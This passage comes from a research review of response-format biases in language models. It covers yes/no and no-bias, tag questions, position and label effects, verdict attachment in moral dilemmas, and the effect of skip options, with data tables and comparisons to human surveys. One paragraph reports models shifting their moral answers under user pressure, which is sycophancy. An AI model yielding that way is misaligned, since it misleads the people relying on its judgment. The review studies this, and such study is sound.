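| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.19 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.12 | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.16 | −0.27 |

Llama's negative bias score for unknown facts is ½ × (0.64 + 0.15), or about 0.40. Across the four models and seven datasets, the score for unknown facts was positive in 24 of 28 cases.

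Sensible caution about unfamiliar claims may explain part of the no-bias, since many specific claims are false. It can't explain all of it, because Llama and GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the affirmative option when they did not have to write "yes" or "no". Labelling the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" also reduced the lean towards no for most of the models. The exception was Mistral, which had little no-bias to begin with, so the bias is not universal even among small models of the same period.

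Asking the models to reason before answering usually raised their negative bias scores. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered yes when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the right author but cited a lack of widely available information about him attending the university, and changed its answer to no.

Allowing the reply "Unanswerable" reduced the no-bias in most cases, because noes were more likely than yeses to become skips. On unknown facts where the correct answer was yes, Llama skipped 79 percent of the questions it had answered no and 43 percent of those it had answered yes. The option also turned correct answers into skips, especially for Qwen, which skipped 60 percent of the questions about known facts that it had correctly answered no.

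### Values, headlines and moral dilemmas

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared yes or no answers with ratings on a scale. They gave five models descriptions of American survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. The models supported 74.5 percent of 210 statements about values when they rated their support from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as support. They supported 60.7 percent when they had to answer yes or no.

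The word "no" doesn't explain this drop. Support was 65.7 percent when 1 stood for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7 percent when the researchers swapped the numbers. Part of the gap may come from converting the scale, because a rating of 6 is only weak support but counts as much as a 10. People also appear to respond differently to the two formats. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13 percent more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a scale.

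The word did matter in their other experiment, where models judged 213 news headlines. They answered yes to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2 percent of the time and to "Is this headline negative?" 40.7 percent of the time. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives −0.36, a large no-bias. With the letters K and L in place of yes and no, the models called 24.6 percent of the headlines positive, compared with 39.9 percent when they answered on a scale. So the binary format made the judgments more negative even without the words yes and no.

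In moral dilemmas, answering no often means doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models usually favoured inaction over action, more strongly than people did. This preference alone would produce many noes to questions such as "Should I do it?" In a second study with 490 participants, they therefore varied the wording while keeping the physical action the same. All the models except GPT-4o still tended to answer no, but the participants did not. The preferences for inaction and for "no" are thus separate effects, which a test with a single wording could not distinguish.

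Pressure from a user can add to a no-bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compared its two-question score with and without such pressure, in 90 combinations of a model and a line of pressure. The score shifted clearly towards no in 37 combinations and towards yes in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points towards no, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who used only one of the two questions could mistake part of such a shift for a change in moral judgment.

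### Tag questions

A tag is a short addition such as "right?" that invites agreement. If models acquiesced as people do, a tag should produce more yeses. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this with 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options of every decision, so that a preference for one option cancels out, and the models could reply only with yes or no. The original study in July covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106, including many current ones.

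| Question about the option | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the better choice? (other option not named) | 48% yes | 41% yes | 68% yes |
| Is it the better choice? (both options named) | 31% yes | 29% yes | 59% yes |
| Should I go with it? | 71% yes | 54% yes | 75% yes |

On average, "right?" made the models less likely to agree, and "maybe?" made them more likely to. The difference between the two tags appeared in nearly every model and in all three wordings. The meaning of "maybe" may partly explain it, because a model can say that Luna might be the better choice and that Willow might be too without contradicting itself.

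When the question named only one option, older models tended to agree more if it included the tag "right?" than if it was neutral, while newer models tended to agree less. The tag raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In several models that agreed more with the tag, replacing yes and no with letters removed much of the increase, so some of it was probably a habit of writing "yes". Of the 49 models that clearly agreed less with the tag, 48 still did when they answered with letters.

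"I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" expresses the same preference without a tag, and it raised agreement by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models had therefore not simply learned to resist users who want agreement. They seem to react more to the form of the question than to the user's wishes.

The size of the tag effect also depends heavily on the wording of the neutral question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect was −19 points when the question named one option, −2 when it named both and −51 when it was "Should I go with it?" The model answered yes to only 2 percent of the neutral questions that named both options, so agreement could fall by only about 2 points. The −2 is therefore little evidence that the model is indifferent to tags.

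A "no" in this experiment does not always mean disagreement. A coder who checked longer replies judged that 24 of the 47 that opened with "no" were refusals or meant "it depends". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only about how often the models agreed. The low share of yes answers when both options appear could be due to models declining to rank two equally good names.

### Why the studies disagree

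Researchers have asked whether models acquiesce since at least 2023, when Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues published *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*. They gave nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation 176 survey questions, both in their ordinary wording and in versions that began with phrases like "Wouldn't you agree that…?". The models generally did not reproduce the human pattern of acquiescence. Braun objects that the negated wording is ambiguous and makes the test unreliable. Huang and colleagues got contradictory replies to such questions, which supports this objection.

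Tjuatja and colleagues found that base models reacted more to these changes in wording than versions tuned with human feedback. In Bhatt and Ivanova's original study, instruction-tuned models were less biased, by an average of 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the dataset and prompt. A sample with many base models will therefore tend to show larger biases than a sample of chatbots. But tuning does not remove every effect of wording. Parikh tested successive training stages of open models and found that the extra agreement with "maybe?" appeared only after the initial training.

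The studies also differ in subject matter. Braun asked about legal documents, where a pair of labels like "Cap" and "Uncapped" can distort the baseline. Bhatt and Ivanova asked about everyday knowledge and still found opposite biases in two datasets. Song and colleagues' findings suggest one reason, since a dataset with more unfamiliar facts should produce more "no" answers.

Most of the studies also used only one prompt, or very few, for each condition, a limitation Braun acknowledges. In Parikh's results, the share of yeses to neutral questions ranged from 31 to 71 percent across three reasonable wordings, so a researcher who used only one of them could have reported a yes-bias, a no-bias or almost no bias.

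Some of the disagreement may also come from real differences between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong yes-biases in some models and strong no-biases in others, so a bias measured in one model with one prompt is weak evidence about any other model. Even in a single model, an excess of "no" answers can combine a preference for the word "no", for its position in the list of options and for rejection itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures these three preferences separately.

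## Separating the judgment from the answer word, its position and the verdict

Suppose a model answers no to "Do you approve of the plan? Answer yes or no" and also to "Do you oppose the plan? Answer yes or no". We can't tell from these answers whether the model is biased toward the word "no", the last option or rejection, because "no" is both the last option and the rejection in each question.

Many studies that find a surplus of "no" answers share this ambiguity. Braun, for example, attributed the surplus to the word "no" but did not vary the order of the answers. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* resolves the ambiguity by varying each factor independently.

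### Stance and bias in a flip pair

Each of Huang's dilemmas offers two courses of action, and the calculation follows one of them throughout. A flip pair is two forms of a question that differ in a single response factor, here the verb. Let p+ be the probability that the model endorses the course when this takes a yes ("Do you approve?"), and p− the probability that it endorses the same course when this takes a no ("Do you oppose?"). Then

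stance: z = p+ + p− − 1

bias: b = p+ − p−

Suppose the model would endorse the course with probability q if the format had no influence. A pull towards yes adds c to p+ and subtracts c from p−. The stance is then 2q − 1 and the bias is 2c, so the two measures separate the model's judgment from the pull. The separation is exact only if the pull is equally strong in both questions.

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. A model that always answers no has p+ = 0 and p− = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. The bias equals the two-question score from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, because the probability of answering yes to "Do you oppose?" is 1 − p−.

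The next step is to ask both questions again with the answers in the opposite order. The following probabilities are invented.

| Printed order | p+ | p− | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes first | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| No first | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

With yes first, a tester who asked only "Do you approve?" would record 35 percent support, while one who asked only "Do you oppose?" would find no opposition in 95 percent of runs. The stance of 0.30 corresponds to 65 percent support in either order. The bias differs between the orders, and this allows us to split it:

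word effect = ½ × (b with yes first + b with no first) = ½ × (−0.60 − 0.20) = −0.40

position effect = ½ × (b with yes first − b with no first) = ½ × (−0.60 + 0.20) = −0.20

The negative word effect shifts answers towards "no", and the negative position effect shifts them towards the last option. When "yes" comes first, "no" is last, so the two effects add up to −0.60. When "no" comes first, they partly cancel, leaving −0.20.

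### Neutral labels and verdict attachment

The word effect of −0.40 is still ambiguous. In all four prompts, "no" also means rejection, so the model may be avoiding affirmation rather than the word "yes". Verdict attachment is a pull towards affirming or rejecting, whatever word or letter expresses it.

Huang measures it by having the model answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The verb, the letter that stands for yes and the printed order each have two versions, which makes eight prompts. The shares of affirmative answers in the table are invented.

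| Letter for yes, printed order | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
|---|---|---|
| A, yes first | 80% | 60% |
| A, no first | 70% | 50% |
| B, yes first | 90% | 70% |
| B, no first | 80% | 60% |

A model that treats the two verbs as opposites and has no verdict attachment would affirm half of the time. This model affirms 70 percent of the time, so its verdict attachment is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = +0.40. The other effects are differences between averages. The model affirms 80 percent of the "approve" questions and 60 percent of the "oppose" questions, so its stance is +0.20. It affirms 10 points less often when A stands for yes, which is a pull of 0.10 towards B. It affirms 10 points more often when yes comes first, which is a pull of 0.10 towards the first option.

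The eight prompts still mention "yes" and "no" in their instructions, although the model writes neither. Huang therefore tried other labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and "yes" and "no" in other languages. The study includes all eight combinations for five pairs of labels.

### Twenty dilemmas and ten models

The study uses 20 moral dilemmas, mostly taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. They cover topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option accepts harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Stance is positive when the model favours the greater good.

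Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, mainly in July and August 2026. Some models were run with more than one reasoning setting, giving 23 configurations, and the study made 1.35 million calls in total. Each call was a new conversation at temperature 1. The yes-or-no part used 12 matched pairs of wordings for every dilemma. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

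The table shows six models with reasoning switched off. The total is the bias when yes is printed first, and verdict attachment comes from the prompts with A and B.

| Model, no reasoning | Total | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
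| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A total of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95 percent of the time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Most of this was a bias towards the word "no", with a smaller bias towards the last option. When the model answered with letters, it affirmed and rejected about equally often.

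Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its total is so small that the 95 percent interval includes zero. It would pass a test that only flips the question and the printed order, and that test would rank it among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. But when the labels were A and B, Luna gave the affirmative answer 71 percent of the time. The attachment was positive with all five pairs of labels at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

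Many of Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable, so its yes or no results rest on 43 percent of the planned sets of four matched prompts, and its letter results cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. The program could read over 95 percent of the model's replies when yes came first but only 56 to 74 percent when no came first, which makes the split between word and position less certain than the total. With the labels 1 and 2, which cover all 18 dilemmas, the verdict attachment was −0.13, so the near-zero figure may not hold for every label.

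In the yes or no format, the word effect includes any verdict attachment. Luna's word effect was −0.03, so if its verdict attachment were +0.42 in that format too, a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" would have to offset it. But when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned towards "I do" by 0.29. This makes it doubtful that the yes or no format merely hides an attachment of the same size. Asking for a letter may create part of the attachment.

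Across the 23 configurations, 139 of 276 effects had 95 percent intervals that excluded zero, where chance alone would give about 14. Every configuration had at least one such effect, and 20 of the 23 had at least one that was larger than 0.05 and remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The three exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

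The large number of calls makes these results look more precise than they are, because running the same dilemmas repeatedly is no substitute for testing more of them. Huang therefore calculates the confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas, of which there are at most 18 for any contrast. A simulation suggested that the nominal 95 percent intervals contain the true value only about 90 percent of the time.

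### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

All these calculations assume that approving of a course is the same as not opposing it. But an undecided person could truthfully answer no to both questions, and the formulas would count this as bias.

Indecision probably doesn't explain the results for Sonnet 4.5. An undecided model should also reject both questions when it answers with letters, and Sonnet 4.5 did not do so with A and B. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas and had a word effect of −0.70, while GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of them and had a word effect of +0.01.

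Huang also tested the assumption directly by asking two complementary questions instead of changing the verb. For example, a tester could ask "Should the doctor tell the family?" and "Should the doctor keep the secret?" A yes to one supports the same course of action as a no to the other. Three models answered the new version with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Total, verb → new questions | Word effect, verb → new questions |
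|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.96 | −0.70 → −0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.94 | −0.40 → −0.58 |

The strong lean towards "no" in the two Claude models therefore does not depend on the verbs, but Luna's verdict attachment does. It fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A and B and from +0.38 to +0.07 with 1 and 2, and the new intervals include zero. A word effect of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. So the +0.42 measures how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose" in particular, and we shouldn't take it as a general tendency to affirm.

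### Robust answers and settled answers

A small bias can mean that the format hardly affects a model, or that the dilemmas were too easy to reveal its effect. If a model's judgment against an action is strong enough, a slight pull towards "yes" won't change its answer.

To distinguish these cases, Huang measured stance without yes or no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and which of the two courses the question named. θ is the difference between the two courses' average ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. It typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the configuration, which is small compared with yes or no biases of up to 0.91.

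The probabilities in a flip pair then follow

p+ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p− = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Susceptibility, m, is how far the format shifts the model's stance. Decisiveness, s, is how gradually the answers change from no to yes as θ rises, so a small s means an abrupt switch. The table shows how the bias changes with θ when m is −0.2 and s is 0.2.

| Stance θ | p+ | p− | Bias b |
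|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 (settled) | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The model's susceptibility is the same in every row, but a tester would find almost no bias using only settled dilemmas and a large bias using only close calls.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is one of three configurations with near-zero totals. It was near its tipping point on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a word effect could easily have shown up. Its fitted m for the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which is fairly good evidence against a large word effect. The model still had a verdict attachment of +0.22.

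Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests that it is pulled towards "no" and towards the first option, but that these pulls are hard to see because its answers to the other dilemmas are settled. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switches so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data are insufficient to determine how susceptible it is.

Decisiveness differs from sampling temperature. Every call used temperature 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models whose token probabilities Huang could read, s was 0.27 and 0.30 without reasoning and fell to about half those values with reasoning, while the sampling behaved as expected for a temperature close to 1.

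If m and s are properties of the model and not of the dilemmas, they should predict the model's bias on new dilemmas. Huang fitted m and s for Haiku 4.5 on the original dilemmas and recorded predictions for ten new ones before decoding the yes or no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32.

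These averages are close, but predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for word and 0.39 for position). Reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect better but the word effect worse. The fit is a good way to check whether a list of questions can reveal a bias, but one test on one model is weak evidence that it can forecast biases elsewhere.

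### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Its influence on the separate effects varied between models, as this comparison of the lowest and highest settings shows.

| Model | Total | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
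| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | 0.00 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.07 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect almost disappeared, but the word effect stayed. Luna's total barely changed while its verdict attachment halved, so someone who tracked only the total would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini developed a word effect, which was largest at the low setting (+0.18).

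Turning reasoning on doesn't guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls and Sonnet 5 in 99.1 percent. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. In a comparison of "reasoning off" with "reasoning low", the model may therefore not reason in either condition, and only the token counts show this.

The readout also affected the results for Sonnet 4.6. At maximum effort, the program could not read 35 percent of the model's yes or no replies, nearly always because the model had put the answer and a full stop together in bold. Including these replies reduces the word effect from −0.16 to −0.11, but the conclusion that reasoning removed mainly the position effect still holds.

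Huang collected these replies about two weeks after the ones without reasoning, which also complicates the comparison. In a separate test of Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning in June and August, one measure of its order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, although the model name had not changed. A measure of its yes or no bias stayed at −0.273. Huang could not identify the cause of the change.

### Decisions in free text

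Removing the answer options also avoids the influence of answer words and positions. Huang showed the models each dilemma with its two courses of action and asked for a decision in their own words. A second model, the judge, then labeled each reply as one course, the other or no clear commitment.

This produced 23,035 replies from 21 of the configurations. Two judges from different companies both found a commitment in 97.5 percent of them. The judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a course, never about which course it chose. Reversing the order of the options shown to the judge did not change the recorded course in any of 2,257 comparisons.

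Huang also labelled 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. These labels almost always matched the judges' verdicts on the direction of a decision, but on whether a reply made a decision at all, they matched one judge only 88 percent of the time and the other 78 percent. The 99.3 percent therefore shows that clear decisions are easy to read, but it is weaker evidence about borderline replies. The high rate of commitment is also partly due to the prompts, at least one of which began with "You must decide."

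Agreement between judges can't show that the free replies reflect the models' stances, so comparison with other measures is more useful here. In the median configuration, free-text decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings across dilemmas, and they matched the stance from the balanced yes or no questions equally well. Three quite different methods thus put the dilemmas in a similar order, even in models with large biases.

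They can also detect real disagreement, as they did with Gemini 3 Flash. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, its θ was +0.99, while the average for the other models was −0.67. Huang checked about 20 of its replies to the dilemmas where it differed most from the others. It had read the rating scales correctly, its explanations supported its ratings, and it chose the sacrifice again in free text, so the unusual result was a difference in stance and not an effect of the format.

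### Position and label effects beyond moral dilemmas

The main weakness of these results is that they come only from moral dilemmas, which the models may have seen in training. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran a similar experiment on a task without moral content. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. Because the sets were random, neither answer should have been more common overall.

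The prompts varied in five features: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question used "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer. Combining these gave 32 prompts for each of 180 groups of sets. GPT-4 chose the first option in 63 percent of cases and the label B over C in 74 percent. When the labels were letters in their usual order and the question was which set was closer, it chose B, the first option, 92 percent of the time.

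On Huang's scale, choosing the first option in 63 percent of cases is a position effect of +0.26. This is similar in size to the effects in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but in the opposite direction, so testers can't correct for position with a fixed rule.

Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label preference but strengthened the effect of order. GPT-4 chose the first option in 54 percent of cases with letters and 73 percent with symbols. Choosing less familiar labels in an attempt to be neutral may therefore give position more influence. In Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the models' moral judgments.

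Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. In a second experiment with 64,800 prompts, it chose the first option 64 to 65 percent of the time with or without this information. Asking for an explanation lowered the share from 68 to 58 percent in the first experiment.

Taking the majority answer across all 32 prompts worked much better, choosing each of the two sets almost exactly half of the time for both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Flipping a coin would give the same split, so Brucks and Toubia also compared the answers for single words with a rough computer measure of similarity. They found that combining prompts improved accuracy as well.

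The experiment with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 provides independent evidence that position and labels have separate effects that a balanced design can cancel. It can't confirm verdict attachment, because the models are old and the task did not involve yes or no. The relative importance of position and labels depends on the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested a newer open model and found that the prompt's framing of its sources had about four times as much influence as their order, and that the model had almost no preference for particular answer words.

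A larger follow-up by Huang and colleagues also tests moral judgments, using up to 105 stories in six languages. With plain questions, every model leaned towards "no" on average in every language tested. The average bias was −0.11, which equals −0.22 on the scale used above because the follow-up halves the difference between the two wordings.

When the models chose between letters that stood for full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", they tended to pick the statement that repeated the question's term. This tendency averaged +0.08, or +0.16 on the earlier scale. It resembles verdict attachment, since repeating the term also affirms the question, but the models may only be repeating the word. Reversing the order of the statements does not remove the tendency, so a tester also needs to ask the question with the opposite term.

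The follow-up also found that the lean towards "no" was strongest for stories about acceptable behaviour, weaker for contested ones and weakest for clear violations, which complicates the idea that bias is largest in close calls. The size of the lean depended heavily on the combination of model and language, which accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the averages. A correction measured in English may therefore be wrong for the same model in Japanese.

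## What a skip can mean and what offering one does

Most of the tests described so far made the model choose between yes and no, even if it was undecided. A skip option removes that pressure, but a skip is harder to interpret than a yes or no because a model can skip a question for several unrelated reasons.

### Five reasons to skip

| Reason for the skip | Example question | What could produce an answer |
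|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | Did it rain in Lisbon on 3 March 1911? | A weather record |
| It has no view | Is blue a nicer colour than green? | Perhaps only a demand to pick one |
| It declines to say | Should the state ban abortion? | Different instructions |
| No permitted answer is right | What is 2 + 2? Answer 3 or 5. | A complete list of options |
| The question is ill-posed | Is the present king of France over 60? | A corrected question |

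A tester can use the last column to find out why a model skipped. A model that answers once it has the weather record skipped because it lacked a fact, and one that answers once the list includes 4 skipped because the list had left out its answer. But a model could skip many real questions for more than one reason. If it skips the question about banning private cars, it may have no view, may be following a rule against taking sides in politics, or may find "city centre" too vague.

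It is especially hard to tell whether a model has no view or is declining to state one. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), three small commercial models answered 50 opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Their replies averaged 2.38 on a hedging scale from 0 to 4 when the prompt invited caveats, but 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer with no maybes or qualifiers. GPT-4o mini, one of the three models, scored all the replies, including its own. It gave the same score as a human rater on only 67 of 100 replies but was within one point on 92, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

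A model with no view could produce this result by picking a side because the prompt demanded one, so the result doesn't show that the models had been holding back views. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that this answer was misleading and that it had left out the qualifiers only because the user wanted none.

### What each label invites

The name of the skip option suggests a reason for using it. "I don't know" suits a missing fact, and "no opinion" suits a matter of taste. "Prefer not to say" implies that there is an answer to hold back. "Skip" suggests no particular reason, so it can cover all five cases but doesn't show which one applies. "Unknown" is particularly ambiguous, since it can mean that the model doesn't know, that nobody knows, or that the information in the question doesn't settle the matter.

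Models may rarely answer "I don't know" unprompted. In *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations*, Franck, Vennos and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4 9,427 yes or no questions from BoolQ, a dataset based on Wikipedia, without format instructions. A second model then estimated how well each reply fitted "yes", "no" and "I don't know". About 51 percent of the replies were probably yes, 24 percent probably no and 25 percent equivocal, or hard to classify. Only about 1 percent were probably "I don't know". GPT-4 did worse on the questions where its replies were equivocal. The best-fitting answer was correct 59 percent of the time in that group, compared with 88 percent in the "probably yes" group.

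Explaining a label can also change how often a model uses it correctly. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,240 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion, to be answered "true", "false" or "unknown". One prompt explained that these meant proved, disproved and impossible to determine, while another gave only the three words. "Unknown" was the correct answer to half of the problems.

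| Model | True/false problems right, labels explained | "Unknown" problems right, labels explained | True/false problems right, bare labels | "Unknown" problems right, bare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 76% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 27% | 12% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 86% | 0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 52% | 45% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 67% | 19% | 62% |

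With the labels explained, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had similar overall accuracy, 49 and 45 percent, both below the 50 percent that a program would score by always answering "unknown". But GPT-3.5 gave that answer more often. It got 76 percent of the "unknown" problems right, so it must have answered "unknown" on at least 38 percent of all the problems. GPT-4o can have done so on at most 32 percent, because it got 63 percent of the true/false problems right and missed most of the "unknown" ones.

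Without the explanations, GPT-4o's pattern reversed. A plausible reason is that an unexplained "unknown" also covers problems the model failed to solve, not just those the premises can't settle. But this can't be a general rule, because Claude's results barely changed and GPT-3.5 got fewer of the "unknown" problems right. Testers comparing skip rates across models should therefore define the label, but still expect models to apply the definition differently.

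### "No opinion" in surveys of people

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer people the option of not giving an opinion. Their standard method is to give each random half of a sample a different version of a question. In an experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, Americans were asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. Half were also told they could say they didn't have enough information. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares the original results with those of a repeat eight years later.

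| Year and version | Not harshly enough | Too harshly or about right | Don't know | "Not harshly enough" among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, option not offered | 77.9% | 15.3% | 6.8% | 84% |
| 1974, option offered | 60.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% | 85% |
| 1982, option not offered | 86.2% | 10.1% | 3.8% | 90% |
| 1982, option offered | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.4% | 89% |

Offering a "don't know" option raised the share of "don't know" answers by 22 points in 1974 and about 11 in 1982, but hardly changed the balance among the remaining answers. Both versions of the question would therefore have led to the same conclusion about the people who gave an opinion. As a share of the whole sample, however, support for harsher courts was nearly 18 points lower in 1974 when the option was offered.

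Such results have two main explanations. One is that many people have no opinion and guess when they have to answer. The other is satisficing, which means doing just enough to get through a questionnaire. On this account, people who do have opinions, or could form them with a little effort, say "don't know" because it's easier.

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues tested these explanations with nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose a "no opinion" option, which the researchers took as a sign of satisficing, though these people may also have known less about the topic. Krosnick and colleagues also found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many survey organisations now leave it out.

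Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, challenge this practice with an online experiment on 4,810 Americans. They reason that guesses should push the overall result towards 50–50, while satisficing should leave the balance unchanged. Across eight political issues, the option changed the balance on only some, generally by one to three points. It mattered most on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. People who chose a side despite having the option were also more confident in their answers than people who didn't have it.

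One participant answered "don't know" about the federal estate tax, was later made to take a side, and complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". For this person, removing the "don't know" option did not uncover a hidden opinion. On some issues, some people who answer "don't know" probably do have an opinion and others don't, so the share of "don't know" answers can't be read directly as the share of people without opinions.

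### Bounds on the forced-choice share

Suppose a model answers yes in 60 of 100 runs, no in 20 and skips the other 20. We can work out what should happen without the skip option if all the option does is remove answers. The 60 yeses and 20 noes would stay as they are, and the 20 skips would become yeses or noes. If a is the fraction of skips that become yes, then

forced yes share = 60 + 20a

Since a must be between 0 and 1, the forced yes share must be between 60 and 80 percent.

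| What the 20 skips become | Forced yes share |
|---|---|
| All noes | 60% |
| Half yeses, half noes | 70% |
| Three yeses for every no, like the other answers | 75% |
| All yeses | 80% |

Of the 80 runs with an answer, 60 are yes, or 75 percent. This equals the yes share under forced choice only if the skipped runs would split in the same proportion as the answered ones. That was roughly true of the people in the courts experiment, but we can't assume it for a model. When Song and colleagues let models reply "Unanswerable", noes were more likely than yeses to turn into skips. If 15 of the 20 skips in the example replaced noes and 5 replaced yeses, the yes share under forced choice would be 65 percent.

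A forced-choice result outside the range shows that offering a skip also changed answers between yes and no. If the model gives 50 yeses under forced choice, at least 10 of the 60 yeses it gave when it could skip would otherwise have been noes.

Chance can also push a result out of the range. With 100 runs in each format, a forced yes share must be about 14 points below 60 before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 1,000 runs in each, about 4 points is enough.

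A result inside the range is weaker evidence, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The range also widens as skips become more common. In the invented example about private cars, the model gave 40 yeses, 12 noes and 48 skips, so a forced yes share anywhere from 40 to 88 percent would have been possible without any yes or no changing. With many questions, it's better to calculate the range for each one, since the overall share can fall inside the overall range even when the shares for some questions fall outside theirs.

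### When every option is wrong

A forced choice can produce an answer that the model would reject in a free reply. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simple sums and two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. The prompt told the models to answer only A or B. One version warned that the right answer might be missing, another gave no hint, and a third told the models to choose an option even if both were wrong. The table shows how often models pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum anyway. The last column shows their accuracy when one of the options was correct.

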